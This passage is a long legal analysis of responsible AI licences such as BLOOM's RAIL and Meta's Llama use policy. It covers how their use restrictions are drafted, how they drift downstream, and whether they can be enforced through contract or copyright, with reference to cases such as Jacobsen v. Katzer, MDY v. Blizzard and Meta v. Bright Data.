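Microsoft could switch off the Israeli military's storage because it ran the servers. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot cut off access to the copies, so a use restriction has to accompany each one. Developers usually do this with a responsible AI licence (RAIL), a public licence that lets anyone reuse a model, code or data but forbids a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the list too. Meta's licence for its Llama models works in much the same way, although Meta does not call it a RAIL.

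### The grant, the list and the duty to pass it on

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) is the founding proposal for responsible AI licences. Developers who worried about misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2, or publish it and give up control over its use. The paper proposes a middle course, which is to publish the model under a licence that restricts its use. It shows how to turn the warnings in a model's documentation into licence terms. For example, one weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States, so the sample clause forbids using it to forecast the weather anywhere else. The paper also includes a specimen licence that adds restrictions to Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits any use.

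The best-known early RAIL covers BLOOM, a language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022. BigScience (2022) gave every user a free, worldwide and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, change and share the model, subject to the document's other terms. An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, many of which later licences repeat. Anyone who distributes BLOOM must include these restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next user, and must give that user a copy of the licence.

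The definitions make this duty broad. Distribution includes letting other people use the model over the internet. The duty also covers derived models, including a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly to BLOOM.

Suppose a start-up retrains BLOOM on medical letters and sells the result to a clinic. The start-up can set its own price and write its own contract. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* explains, for a similar licence, that a distributor may use any legal agreement that contains the use restrictions and is consistent with them. If the start-up leaves the restrictions out, it breaks BLOOM's licence. But the clinic may never learn that they exist, and BigScience would struggle to show that the clinic had agreed to them.

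BLOOM's licence also provides few remedies if somebody ignores its list of forbidden uses. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues let the developer end the licence, demand every copy back and publish a notice of the violation for a year. BLOOM's licence has no term that ends the copyright licence after a forbidden use. In it, BigScience reserves the right to restrict such uses "remotely or otherwise", but that is little help once the model is on somebody else's computer. In a later licence, BigCode made compliance with its list "a condition to the grants", which may affect whether a breach is copyright infringement.

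### Three of BLOOM's restrictions applied

To enforce any of the 13 restrictions, BigScience would first have to prove that the user's system runs on BLOOM or a model derived from it, which can be hard if the user has not said so. What else BigScience would have to prove depends on the restriction.

The first restriction covers any use that "violates any applicable national, federal, state, local or international law or regulation". A gang that uses BLOOM to write emails that trick people out of their bank passwords clearly breaks it, and BigScience would need to show the fraud and the model's part in it. A harder case is a group of exiles in Germany who use BLOOM to write leaflets criticising the ruler of a country where such criticism is a crime. The leaflets are legal in Germany, but the licence doesn't explain which law is "applicable", so a court would have to decide that before hearing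 evidence of what the foreign law forbids. BigScience presumably didn't intend to help enforce censorship, but its wording could be read to prohibit the leaflets.

This restriction forbids only what is already illegal, but it lets the developer bring its own claim against a user who breaks the law. Its scope changes whenever the law changes, as does the scope of the Pentagon's permission for "all lawful purposes".

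BLOOM's licence also bans "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights". A housing office breaks this rule if it lets the model reject benefit claims that no employee reads. It is less clear whether the office breaks it if an employee approves 300 of the model's recommendations a day, spending a few seconds on each. The office would argue that a person made every decision, so the process was not "fully" automated. BigScience would want the office's records of how long employees spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the model, but it could probably get them only by suing.

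The same restriction also covers automated decisions that create or modify a binding obligation, whether or not they harm anyone. On a literal reading, a shoe shop breaks the licence if its chatbot accepts orders, because each order creates a contract. The drafters probably had loans and evictions in mind, but they did not limit the clause to those.

The third example is a ban on using BLOOM to "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". An app that reads a patient's blood test and recommends a dose clearly breaches it. This breach is also the easiest of the three to prove, since anyone can install the app, ask it a question and keep the answer. It is less clear whether a hospital breaches the ban by using BLOOM to put a doctor's written advice into plainer language. The hospital would say that the doctor gives the advice and the model only rewords it. BigScience would have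 to show that the model's version added to the advice or changed it, perhaps by comparing the two texts.

The hospital might also argue that the word "and" limits the clause to uses that both give advice and interpret results. A court would probably reject that reading because it would let an app give dangerous advice as long as it ignored test results, though writing "or" in the clause would have avoided the question.

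### What other licences forbid

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, compared seven licences, including BLOOM's and Llama 2's, and sorted 77 clauses into 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences had terms on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most had one on privacy. Only some restricted medical or military uses. One of the 22 restrictions allows medical advice if a health professional oversees it, which would settle the hospital's case in a way that BLOOM's flat ban does not.

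Small differences in wording matter even when licences address the same conduct. BLOOM's users may not "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy forbids users to engage in or promote harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. A harsh restaurant review disparages the chef, so writing one with these models may breach BLOOM's licence but not Llama's. The reviewer could argue that "otherwise harass" means the clause covers only disparagement that amounts to harassment. Anyone who builds a product from both models has to comply with both versions.

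McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released projects under such licences. One said the team had neither the expertise nor the resources to draft a licence. The researchers therefore recommended standard clauses that developers could select to suit their project, and in March 2024 they put a licence generator online. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reported that people had used it to create 308 licences by May 2025. Every licence contained ten mandatory restrictions, and users could choose from 15 more. They seldom chose the ones about warfare, injury or death.

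### How common these licences are

Most counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The figures below use different samples and definitions, so they show only a rough trend.

| Date | Models counted | Share with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Models with a licence | 1% (RAILs only) |
| January 2023 | Models with a licence | 10% (RAILs only) |
| January 2024 | 174,163 models with a licence | 24.0% (RAILs only) |
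| May 2025 | Almost 650,000 models with a licence | 12.1% (RAILs and similar licences) |
| January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | 21.2% (including separate policies) |

The image generator Stable Diffusion contributed much to the rise to 24.0%, or 41,700 models, because many models derived from it kept its licence. The fall by 2025 may be partly due to how licences were classified. In an April 2025 count, another team put 19.0% of the models that had a licence in its category for machine-learning licences.

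*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.8% of 500 models had custom licences with use restrictions, such as responsible AI licences (RAILs) and the Llama licence. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy. Fully permissive licences covered 61.4%.

Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the models' pages nor their licences refer to it. Under the *Northrop Grumman* test for incorporation by reference, the policy is therefore unlikely to bind someone who only downloads Qwen.

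Some large developers have dropped their restrictions. The older *Gemma Terms of Use* made Google's list of prohibited uses part of the agreement, but Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new models would use Apache 2.0, which it praised for its "well-understood terms". DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0.

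*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developers release the model under Apache 2.0 but require people who download it from Hugging Face to agree to an acceptable-use policy first. This gives the developers better evidence of consent than a link to the policy would. However, Apache 2.0 allows the first user to give copies to others without any use restriction, and those people are never asked to agree to the policy. It is also unclear which text prevails when the policy forbids a use that the licence permits. An order-of-precedence clause could settle this for the first user, but later recipients would be covered only if the first user had a duty to pass on the policy.

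### What happens to the restrictions downstream

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether software developers keep the restrictions. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. On GitHub, where programmers share code, they found 136,375 projects that ran one of these models. They could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application, and the licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%).

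In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence with use restrictions and the application had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the applications built on such models had a licence of the same kind as the model's. Jewitt and colleagues call this loss of terms "license drift".

These figures count licence labels, not forbidden uses, and they probably overstate how often developers broke a licence. Many of the applications use a line of code to fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the user can find the original licence, instead of including a copy. BLOOM's licence requires people who distribute the model to pass on its restrictions, and a programmer who writes that line arguably doesn't distribute it. But the licence separately requires people to make their own users comply, so the programmer could still be in breach. The share of conflicts also depends on which compatibility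 rules are used. When the researchers applied the European Union's rules, which don't cover AI use restrictions, only 3.2% of the links conflicted.

Retrained models are better evidence, because whoever publishes one is distributing a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, reports that licences drift from Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL towards permissive ones between a model and its descendants. A developer who retrains BLOOM and publishes the result under an MIT licence without BLOOM's use restrictions has almost certainly broken the duty to pass them on.

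Carelessness explains at least some of this. Permissive licences mainly require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice, yet developers often fail to do even that. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that when models came with complete notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Developers who leave out a two-line notice are also unlikely to copy a list of 13 forbidden uses into their own terms.

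### Meta's use policy and the military ban

Meta puts its usage restrictions in a document separate from the licence. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to follow applicable law and the Llama 4 use policy, and gives the policy's web address. The *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has a matching term for its own policy, which it expressly incorporates. Because each generation has its own policy at its own address, the Llama 4 rules do not automatically apply to someone still using Llama 3.1.

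Meta can edit the text at that address, though. Unless the licence provides for updates, the version the user accepted probably applies, so a cautious company should save a copy on the day it downloads the model.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military use within a longer sentence that forbids users to engage in or assist "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", including uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The policy also lists activities under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for weapons and related technology.

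This structure allows two readings. Either all military uses are forbidden, because Meta has decided that they all count as dangerous, or only those that present a risk of death or injury are forbidden.

| Use of Llama | If all military uses count as dangerous | If the use itself must be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets for an air strike | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Planning fuel deliveries to a front line | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
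| Scheduling dental appointments at an army base | Forbidden | Allowed |

The word "including" favours the broader reading, because it introduces uses that Meta placed inside the dangerous category. The army dentist could reply that the examples illustrate the general words and should not extend the ban to uses those words plainly don't cover. If a court still found the sentence unclear, it might interpret it against Meta, which wrote the policy without negotiating it with anyone. Clearer wording could either cover the dentist, as in "Customer shall not use Llama for any armed force", or leave the dentist out by banning only use "to plan or carry out attacks".

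### Chinese researchers and the American exception

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese People's Liberation Army had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot intended for military work such as gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The researchers had described it in a published paper. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

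This alleged breach was unusually easy to prove, because the researchers had named the model and its purpose themselves, and intelligence work for an army falls within the ban on either reading. Better drafting would not have helped, because Meta had no practical way to stop them. It could not switch off a copy on a Chinese server, and a Chinese court was unlikely to order its own country's military researchers to delete one.

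Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies for defence and national security work, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta did not write this exception into the wording of its military ban. The 2025 Llama 4 policy prohibits the same military uses as the Llama 3 policy, and the wording of that ban does not distinguish between the Chinese and US militaries.

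A company can usually give up its own contractual rights by a clear statement, and American courts are reluctant to let it withdraw that statement once others have relied on it. Lockheed Martin therefore faces little risk from the policy's text. A ten-person firm that writes software for Lockheed Martin is less secure, because Meta did not name it in the announcement and "contractor" might not include a contractor's suppliers. Meta could also withdraw the exception for future work. A signed permission that names the project would protect the firm much better than a public announcement.

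Even so, the missing contract language matters less here than it did for OpenAI's assurance about the NSA, because Meta's statement removes a limit on the customer instead of adding one.

Meta could have added the exception to the policy in a few words, such as "except by or for an agency of the United States government". Small contractors would then have known whether the ban applied to them. The added words would also have shown that the ban now depends on whose military is using the model, although the sentence containing the ban refers only to the risk of death and injury.

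### Norms, and removal from hosting sites

Contractor and colleagues, who support these licences, point out that companies' lawyers check the licence of any software before the company uses it, so a restriction can deter a large firm even if the developer never sues. This deterrent effect is weaker for individuals and practically absent for a foreign army. The licences may also help build shared norms. McDuff and colleagues found considerable overlap between the restrictions different developers chose, which suggests some agreement about what counts as misuse.

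Hosting sites could act where the developer can't. Chae and colleagues propose that these sites remove, delist or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. A site can already do this under its own terms, but a licence gives it grounds for doing so that the model's developer chose and the uploader accepted.

Removal by the hosting site works best for breaches that are visible in the model itself. For example, the Llama 4 policy forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. If somebody publishes a version of Llama retrained to answer dangerous requests, the site can test it against the original and take it down. The site can also check whether a retrained model still carries the licence. But it cannot see that a housing office is using an unmodified model to reject benefit claims. Removal also makes new copies harder to find but does not affect those people have already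 downloaded.

### The open-source objection

Critics say the terms are too vague to follow. An early example is the licence for JSON, a format for exchanging data, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Even Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can persuade themselves they are not doing evil. Modern RAILs are far more specific, but they still confuse people. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified online discussions about licences. Questions about what a licence allowed made up 21.1% of the 171 discussions about language models, compared with 3.6% of the 337 about ordinary software. Half of the language-model discussions were still open after two years, so many people who asked may never have got an answer.

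A restriction can also be clear but too broad. BLOOM's licence requires users to disclose that its text is machine generated. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher replying to yjernite objected that this affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Labelling such text as machine generated could defeat its purpose. An exception for research would have met this objection without weakening the rule against fake news.

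Lack of enforcement is harder to fix. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues wrote that tools for finding breaches were "severely lacking" and that courts had not tested the clauses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which draws on interviews, still found no established precedents or reliable enforcement. It warned that developers may wrongly assume that users are obeying the restrictions. A licence could then do harm, even though each of its clauses forbids something bad, if its apparent protection leads a developer to publish a dangerous model they would otherwise have kept private.

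Many open-source developers would object even to a precise and well-enforced restriction, because they think people should be free to run software for any purpose and that punishing harmful uses should be left to the law. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that discriminate against a "field of endeavor". Developers also cannot put code licensed under the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, under a RAIL, because the GPL does not let people add restrictions when they pass the software on.

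Better drafting cannot settle that disagreement, and some developers have wavered. Stable Diffusion was released first under a licence with use restrictions, then under an open-source licence, and later under a RAIL again.

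## When breaking a licence restriction has a legal consequence

If a user agreed to a licence and breaks one of its restrictions, the developer can sue for breach of contract. The developer would usually prefer to sue for copyright infringement, because the remedies are stronger and copyright also binds people who never agreed to the licence. The wording of the restriction partly determines which claim is available. A condition is a term on which the permission itself depends, so a user who breaks it may be copying without permission. Breaking a covenant, which is a promise, is only a breach of contract.

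### "Provided that" in a licence for model-train software

The leading case on conditions in open-source licences is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Anyone could download it for free under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included some of DecoderPro's files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what the company had changed.

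Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, an order for Katzer to stop while the case continued. The trial judge refused because he thought the licence was so broad that Katzer had at most broken a promise. Judge Hochberg, writing for the appeals court, disagreed because the licence described its terms as "conditions" and let users copy, modify and distribute the files "provided that" they marked their changes. Under California law, "provided that" normally creates a condition.

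Katzer also argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the program away. Hochberg answered that the notices led users back to Jacobsen's project, where they might help improve it. The court sent the case back for findings on whether Jacobsen was likely to win, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008). The parties ended a later appeal by agreement in 2010.

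The same words may be less effective in New York. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* points out that New York law presumes a contract term is a covenant rather than a condition. A drafter who wants a condition should therefore write that the permission ends if the user breaks the term.

### A ban on game bots

Even that may not be enough under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a bot that plays the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft for its user, and made $3.5 million from about 120,000 licences. Blizzard's terms banned bots with the words "You agree that you will not". Playing the game copies its software into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that players who used Glider were making that copy without permission and that MDY was liable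 for helping them. The trial court agreed and awarded Blizzard $6.5 million on this and other claims.

Judge Callahan rejected the copyright claim for two reasons. The first was the wording of the terms, which did not make the licence depend on avoiding bots. Delaware law, which governed the terms, treats an unclear term as a covenant where possible.

The second reason is that, however a licence is worded, breaking it infringes copyright only if the user both exceeds the licence and exercises one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. These are the rights to copy the work, distribute it, adapt it, and perform or display it publicly. Callahan borrowed an example from an earlier case. A licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies infringes copyright, but reading the last ten pages only breaks the contract, because copyright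 does not cover reading.

Glider did not copy or alter the game's software, so using it did not infringe copyright. If Blizzard had won this point, Callahan wrote, a software company could turn "any disfavored conduct" into copyright infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it. The court left open one possible exception for users who keep using software without paying for it.

### Applying the test to a harmful use

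Suppose an app uses BLOOM to recommend doses to patients, which the model's licence forbids. Giving medical advice is not one of the exclusive rights that copyright grants, so in the Ninth Circuit the app's owner has broken a contractual promise but has probably not infringed copyright. Calling the ban "a condition to the grants", as the later BigCode licence does, would fix the wording, but giving medical advice would still not be one of those rights.

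A start-up that retrains BLOOM and sells the result without the list of forbidden uses is easier to sue for infringement, because adapting and distributing a work are both exclusive rights of the copyright holder. Jacobsen's terms passed for the same reason, since they governed how people modified and distributed his files. If the licence makes passing on the list a condition, BLOOM's developer may have a stronger copyright claim against the start-up for leaving out the list than for using the model to give dangerous medical advice.

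A developer could instead grant a narrower permission, such as "You may copy the model only to summarise medical research." The Ninth Circuit cited a case in which a builder probably infringed copyright by using an architect's plans for a project that the licence did not cover. By analogy, a company that installs the model on 20 servers to run a dosing app has made 20 copies for a purpose the developer did not allow. The company would reply that the developer is trying to control medical advice, not copying. The developer's argument is better than Blizzard's, but a court could still see the narrow permission as another way of turning conduct the developer dislikes into infringement.

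In the United States, the owner of a copy of a program may run it without a licence, and someone who downloads an open model such as BLOOM could argue that they own their copy. The Ninth Circuit treats users as licensees rather than owners if the contract describes them that way, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. Blizzard's contract did all three, but BLOOM's licence encourages people to pass copies on.

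### Whether there is any copyright to license

All of this assumes that the developer owns a copyright in the model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that it does. They examined four things that a developer might claim:

- **Outputs.** The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it treats a prompt much like instructions to a commissioned artist. If anybody owns the output, it is probably the user. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in outputs to their users.
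- **Weights.** An automated training process sets these billions of numbers, and no person chooses them one by one. They also work like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures.
- **Training data.** Developers rarely own it, and collecting everything available online is not a creative selection. A developer that claimed its model contains the training works would also be helping the authors who are suing AI companies.
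- **Software for running the model.** Copyright probably protects this code, but users can usually run the same weights with other software.

The best reply is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, which courts protect although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a machine translates object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer could respond that its staff spent months selecting examples and correcting the model's behaviour, which is far more control than a user exercises by typing a prompt. That might persuade a judge that a human author was involved, but the developer would still have to show that the weights are more than a procedure.

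*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) and the Copyright Office's January 2025 report both leave open who, if anyone, owns a model's weights. In *Thaler*, the D.C. Circuit confirmed that copyright requires a human author, but it did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough because the applicant had named a machine as the only author. The Copyright Office's report, which was about outputs, concluded that prompts alone generally give users too little control to be authors.

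Meta briefly acted as though it owned a copyright in its weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, the company sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, then gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

A developer without a copyright has to rely on its contract, and must first prove that the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, but the Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI itself ran a public page where anyone could use its image generator without seeing any terms.

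The second obstacle is preemption, which means that federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims, including some contract claims. Congress left facts and ideas free to copy, and a state could undo that choice by enforcing contracts that forbid copying them. A contract claim can therefore fail even though copyright does not protect the material.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the main authority for enforcing the contract anyway. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that barred commercial use, and Judge Easterbrook enforced the licence against a buyer who ignored it. In a passage that the Ninth Circuit quoted in the Glider case, he reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties, and "strangers may do as they please". On this view, copyright law almost never displaces a contract, because a contract claim requires the other side's agreement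 and a copyright claim does not.

Judge Alsup reached the opposite result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial court decision that Henderson and Lemley describe. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms forbade. X did not own the posts, since its users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to display them. Alsup held that federal law displaced X's claims for three reasons. X was trying to exclude others from posts it had no right to exclude them from. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted material that Congress left free, such as user names and counts of likes.

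The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Easterbrook asked whether a contract right is equivalent to copyright, while Alsup asked whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. A court could accept Easterbrook's answer and still adopt Alsup's approach. Alsup objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and he distinguished them from contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is therefore much less vulnerable to his argument than a chatbot's terms of service.

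The purpose of the restriction matters too. A ban on copying a chatbot's answers closely resembles copyright, whereas a ban on using the chatbot to impersonate a real person protects that person's privacy. Alsup accepted that copyright law does not override privacy laws. BLOOM's rule that users must disclose machine-generated text is harder to classify because it protects readers from deception but also controls how people distribute text that BigScience probably doesn't own.

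Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific bans on conduct far removed from copying to have the best chance of being enforced, at least against users who agreed to them. The Ninth Circuit's Glider decision also gives providers some support, because it held that copyright law did not displace Blizzard's claim that MDY had interfered with its contracts. X revived part of its case in November 2024, when the court allowed an amended claim that bots had caused server failures, a harm that copyright law does not address.

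### What a provider can recover

A provider that sues for breach of contract can normally recover the loss it proves. For a harmful use, that loss may be close to nothing, because most of the harm falls on someone else. If a user harasses a journalist with a free model, for example, the provider loses no sales. It might claim damage to its reputation, but it would have to show how much business it lost and that this user caused the loss.

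Copyright law gives the owner broader remedies than contract law. The owner can claim its own loss plus the infringer's profits from the infringement. If it registered the copyright in time, it can instead ask for statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss, though the highest awards are for wilful infringement. A court can also order the infringer to pay the owner's legal fees. A provider relying on contract law can partly make up for the narrower remedies by agreeing in advance on a sum payable for each breach. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if they are a penalty.

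An injunction may be more useful to a provider than damages, because it stops the use. When Jacobsen sued, courts in the Ninth Circuit presumed that copyright infringement causes irreparable harm, which made an injunction easier to get. The Federal Circuit noted that a 2006 Supreme Court decision had put this presumption in doubt, so copyright claims have probably lost some of their advantage over contract claims. Contract law also allows injunctions when damages would be inadequate, and a provider that can't put a figure on its loss can argue that they would be.

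Termination is the easiest remedy because the provider doesn't have to go to court first. For a downloaded model, though, termination changes only the user's legal position. If copyright protects the weights, a user who keeps copying them after termination has no licence, so the developer no longer has to show that the forbidden use was linked to an exclusive right. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer can only enforce the user's promise to stop.

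California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. Henderson and Lemley doubt that private licences can do much to enforce this. But the Act also requires the customer to stop using the system after revocation, and that duty does not depend on copyright.

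### People who never agreed

Someone who gets a model from a friend or an unofficial website has usually made no promise to the developer. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can still sue for unauthorised copying. Otherwise, the developer may have a claim only against the person who passed the model on, and that claim fails if the licence allowed sharing, as open licences do.

A provider can sometimes sue a third party who helps its customers break their contracts. Blizzard made such a claim against MDY under Arizona law. It had to prove that it had valid contracts with players, that MDY knew about them and intentionally caused players to break them, that MDY acted improperly, and that Blizzard suffered damage. The Ninth Circuit found that only the question of impropriety needed a trial.

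Blizzard's drafting weakened its case. When Donnelly wrote Glider, the terms banned "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software" but did not mention bots. The court found those words ambiguous and thought a jury might decide that MDY had a legitimate interest in continuing to sell a product that the terms had not clearly banned. A developer that wants to stop others from selling tools for misusing its model should therefore name the misuse in its terms before the tools appear.

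Blizzard did win on one point, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids selling tools that get around technical controls on access to a copyrighted work. Blizzard used software called Warden to keep bots off its servers, and MDY had redesigned Glider to avoid detection. The court held MDY liable because Warden controlled access to the live game. An AI developer would have trouble making the same argument about a model's refusals. The output that a refusal blocks is probably not a copyrighted work, and the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the DMCA.

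### Suing the US government

A vendor can sue the US government only where Congress has consented, and for contracts Congress has mainly consented to claims for money. The vendor first submits its claim to the agency's contracting officer, then takes any dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The board or court can award damages and sometimes declare what a contract means, but it generally can't order an agency to stop using a product.

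Drafting the restriction as a condition does not avoid this limit. When the government infringes a copyright, the owner can only seek compensation from it in the Court of Federal Claims and cannot get an injunction. The same rule protects contractors that infringe for the government with its consent. Anthropic could ask a federal trial court to block the Pentagon's sanctions because it argued that they violated statutes and the Constitution, not that the Pentagon had broken a contract.

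If the Pentagon used OpenAI's system for forbidden surveillance, OpenAI would therefore have to put a dollar figure on its loss. It could claim the extra fee the Pentagon would have paid for a broader licence, but the Pentagon could answer that it would have paid nothing more, since it expected every supplier to accept all lawful uses. The people under surveillance could not claim under the contract, because they were not parties to it. A fee set in the contract for each forbidden use would make OpenAI's claim easier to prove, but OpenAI would still have to find out about the use. If it can show a violation, its right to terminate is probably worth more than its claim for damages.

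### One restriction drafted three ways

Suppose a developer publishes a model for free download, under a licence that users must click to accept. It wants to prevent users from identifying people by their faces, and could write the restriction in any of these ways:

- **Covenant:** "Customer shall not use the model to identify people from images of their faces."
- **Condition:** "Customer may copy and run the model, provided that Customer does not use it to identify people from images of their faces."
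- **Right to terminate:** "If Customer uses the model to identify people from images of their faces, Provider may end this licence by written notice. Customer shall then stop using the model and delete every copy."

A security firm accepts the licence, uses the model to identify shoppers from shop cameras and makes a profit of $200,000. The developer loses no sales. It sends the firm a notice to stop, which under the third wording also ends the licence, but the firm carries on.

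| | Covenant | Condition | Right to terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the notice | Breach of contract | Infringement only if the weights have copyright and a court finds the link to an exclusive right | Probably no breach |
| Money for that use | Little or nothing | Up to $200,000 in profits if it is infringement; otherwise perhaps nothing | Nothing |
| Use after the notice | A further breach | Same as before the notice | Breach of the promise to stop; also infringement if the weights have copyright |

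The condition has the largest possible reward but is also the riskiest. A pure condition contains no promise, so if a court finds no infringement, the firm can argue that it hasn't broken a contract either. The right to terminate has a different gap, because it never actually forbids the use. The developer can close both gaps by combining the three:

"Customer promises not to use the model to identify people from images of their faces. Customer may copy and run the model only while it keeps this promise. If Provider reasonably believes that Customer has broken it, Provider may end this licence by written notice, and Customer must then stop using the model and delete every copy."

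The developer can now sue for breach of the promise even if the weights have no copyright. It can act on a reasonable belief that the firm has broken the promise, as under Microsoft's AI terms. If the firm ignores the notice, the developer can ask a court to enforce the promise to delete the model. Breach of that promise is easier to prove because the developer only has to show that the firm still has the model.

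The caution that makes companies obey a doubtful restriction can also deter useful work. As Henderson and Lemley point out, Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for researchers who remove them to test the model. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses penalising companies that fill their contracts with unenforceable terms. Such a penalty would give developers a reason to drop bans they don't expect to defend in court.

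## Terms against scraping and against training competing models

AI companies forbid customers to train rival models on a chatbot's answers, while website owners accuse AI companies of ignoring terms against scraping (copying data from websites with automated software). US courts have decided several scraping disputes but apparently none about training on a rival's outputs, so the scraping cases are the best available guide to both kinds of terms.

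### What counts as "using" Facebook

Bright Data, the Israeli company that X sued for selling its users' public posts, also sold data from Facebook and Instagram, including a set of 615 million Instagram records priced at $860,000. Meta, which owns both sites, sued it in January 2023 for breaking their terms. Bright Data admitted that it had collected data by automated means and that it had been bound by the terms, because it had kept accounts on both sites for advertising. But it said it had scraped only pages that anyone could see without logging in, and Meta could not prove otherwise.

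In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Facebook's ban on automated data collection did not apply to a company scraping public pages while logged out. The ban was broadly worded: "You may not access or collect data from our Products using automated means" without permission. But the terms governed "your use of Facebook", and Judge Chen held that the company was not "using" Facebook in that sense.

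Chen interpreted "use" by reading the rest of the document. A section headed "Who can use Facebook" consisted of rules about accounts, such as giving a real name and not sharing a password. The terms also promised users a personalised service funded by personalised advertising, and Meta could provide that service only to people who had logged in.

Meta had good arguments too. The ban on automated collection did not mention accounts. Instagram's terms applied when people "create an Instagram account or use Instagram", which suggests that somebody can use Instagram without creating an account. Bright Data answered that people first create an account and then use it. Chen found both readings reasonable and looked at evidence outside the contract. Facebook's help pages told people they had to create an account "in order to use Facebook". The 2009 terms had bound anyone "accessing or using our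 website", registered or not, and Meta had since removed those words. Chen resolved any remaining doubt against Meta because it had written a standard contract that users could not negotiate.

Companies shorten their terms for many reasons, so the deletion is weak evidence that Meta meant to permit scraping. The deleted words are better evidence that Meta knew how to write a restriction that covered logged-out visitors. A provider that simplifies its policy can therefore narrow a restriction without intending to.

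### A ban that outlives the account

After Meta told it to stop scraping, Bright Data closed its accounts in December 2022 but kept scraping. Under Facebook's terms, the agreement ended when an account closed, "but the following provisions will remain in place". Those provisions included the whole section containing the scraping ban, so Meta argued that the ban lasted forever.

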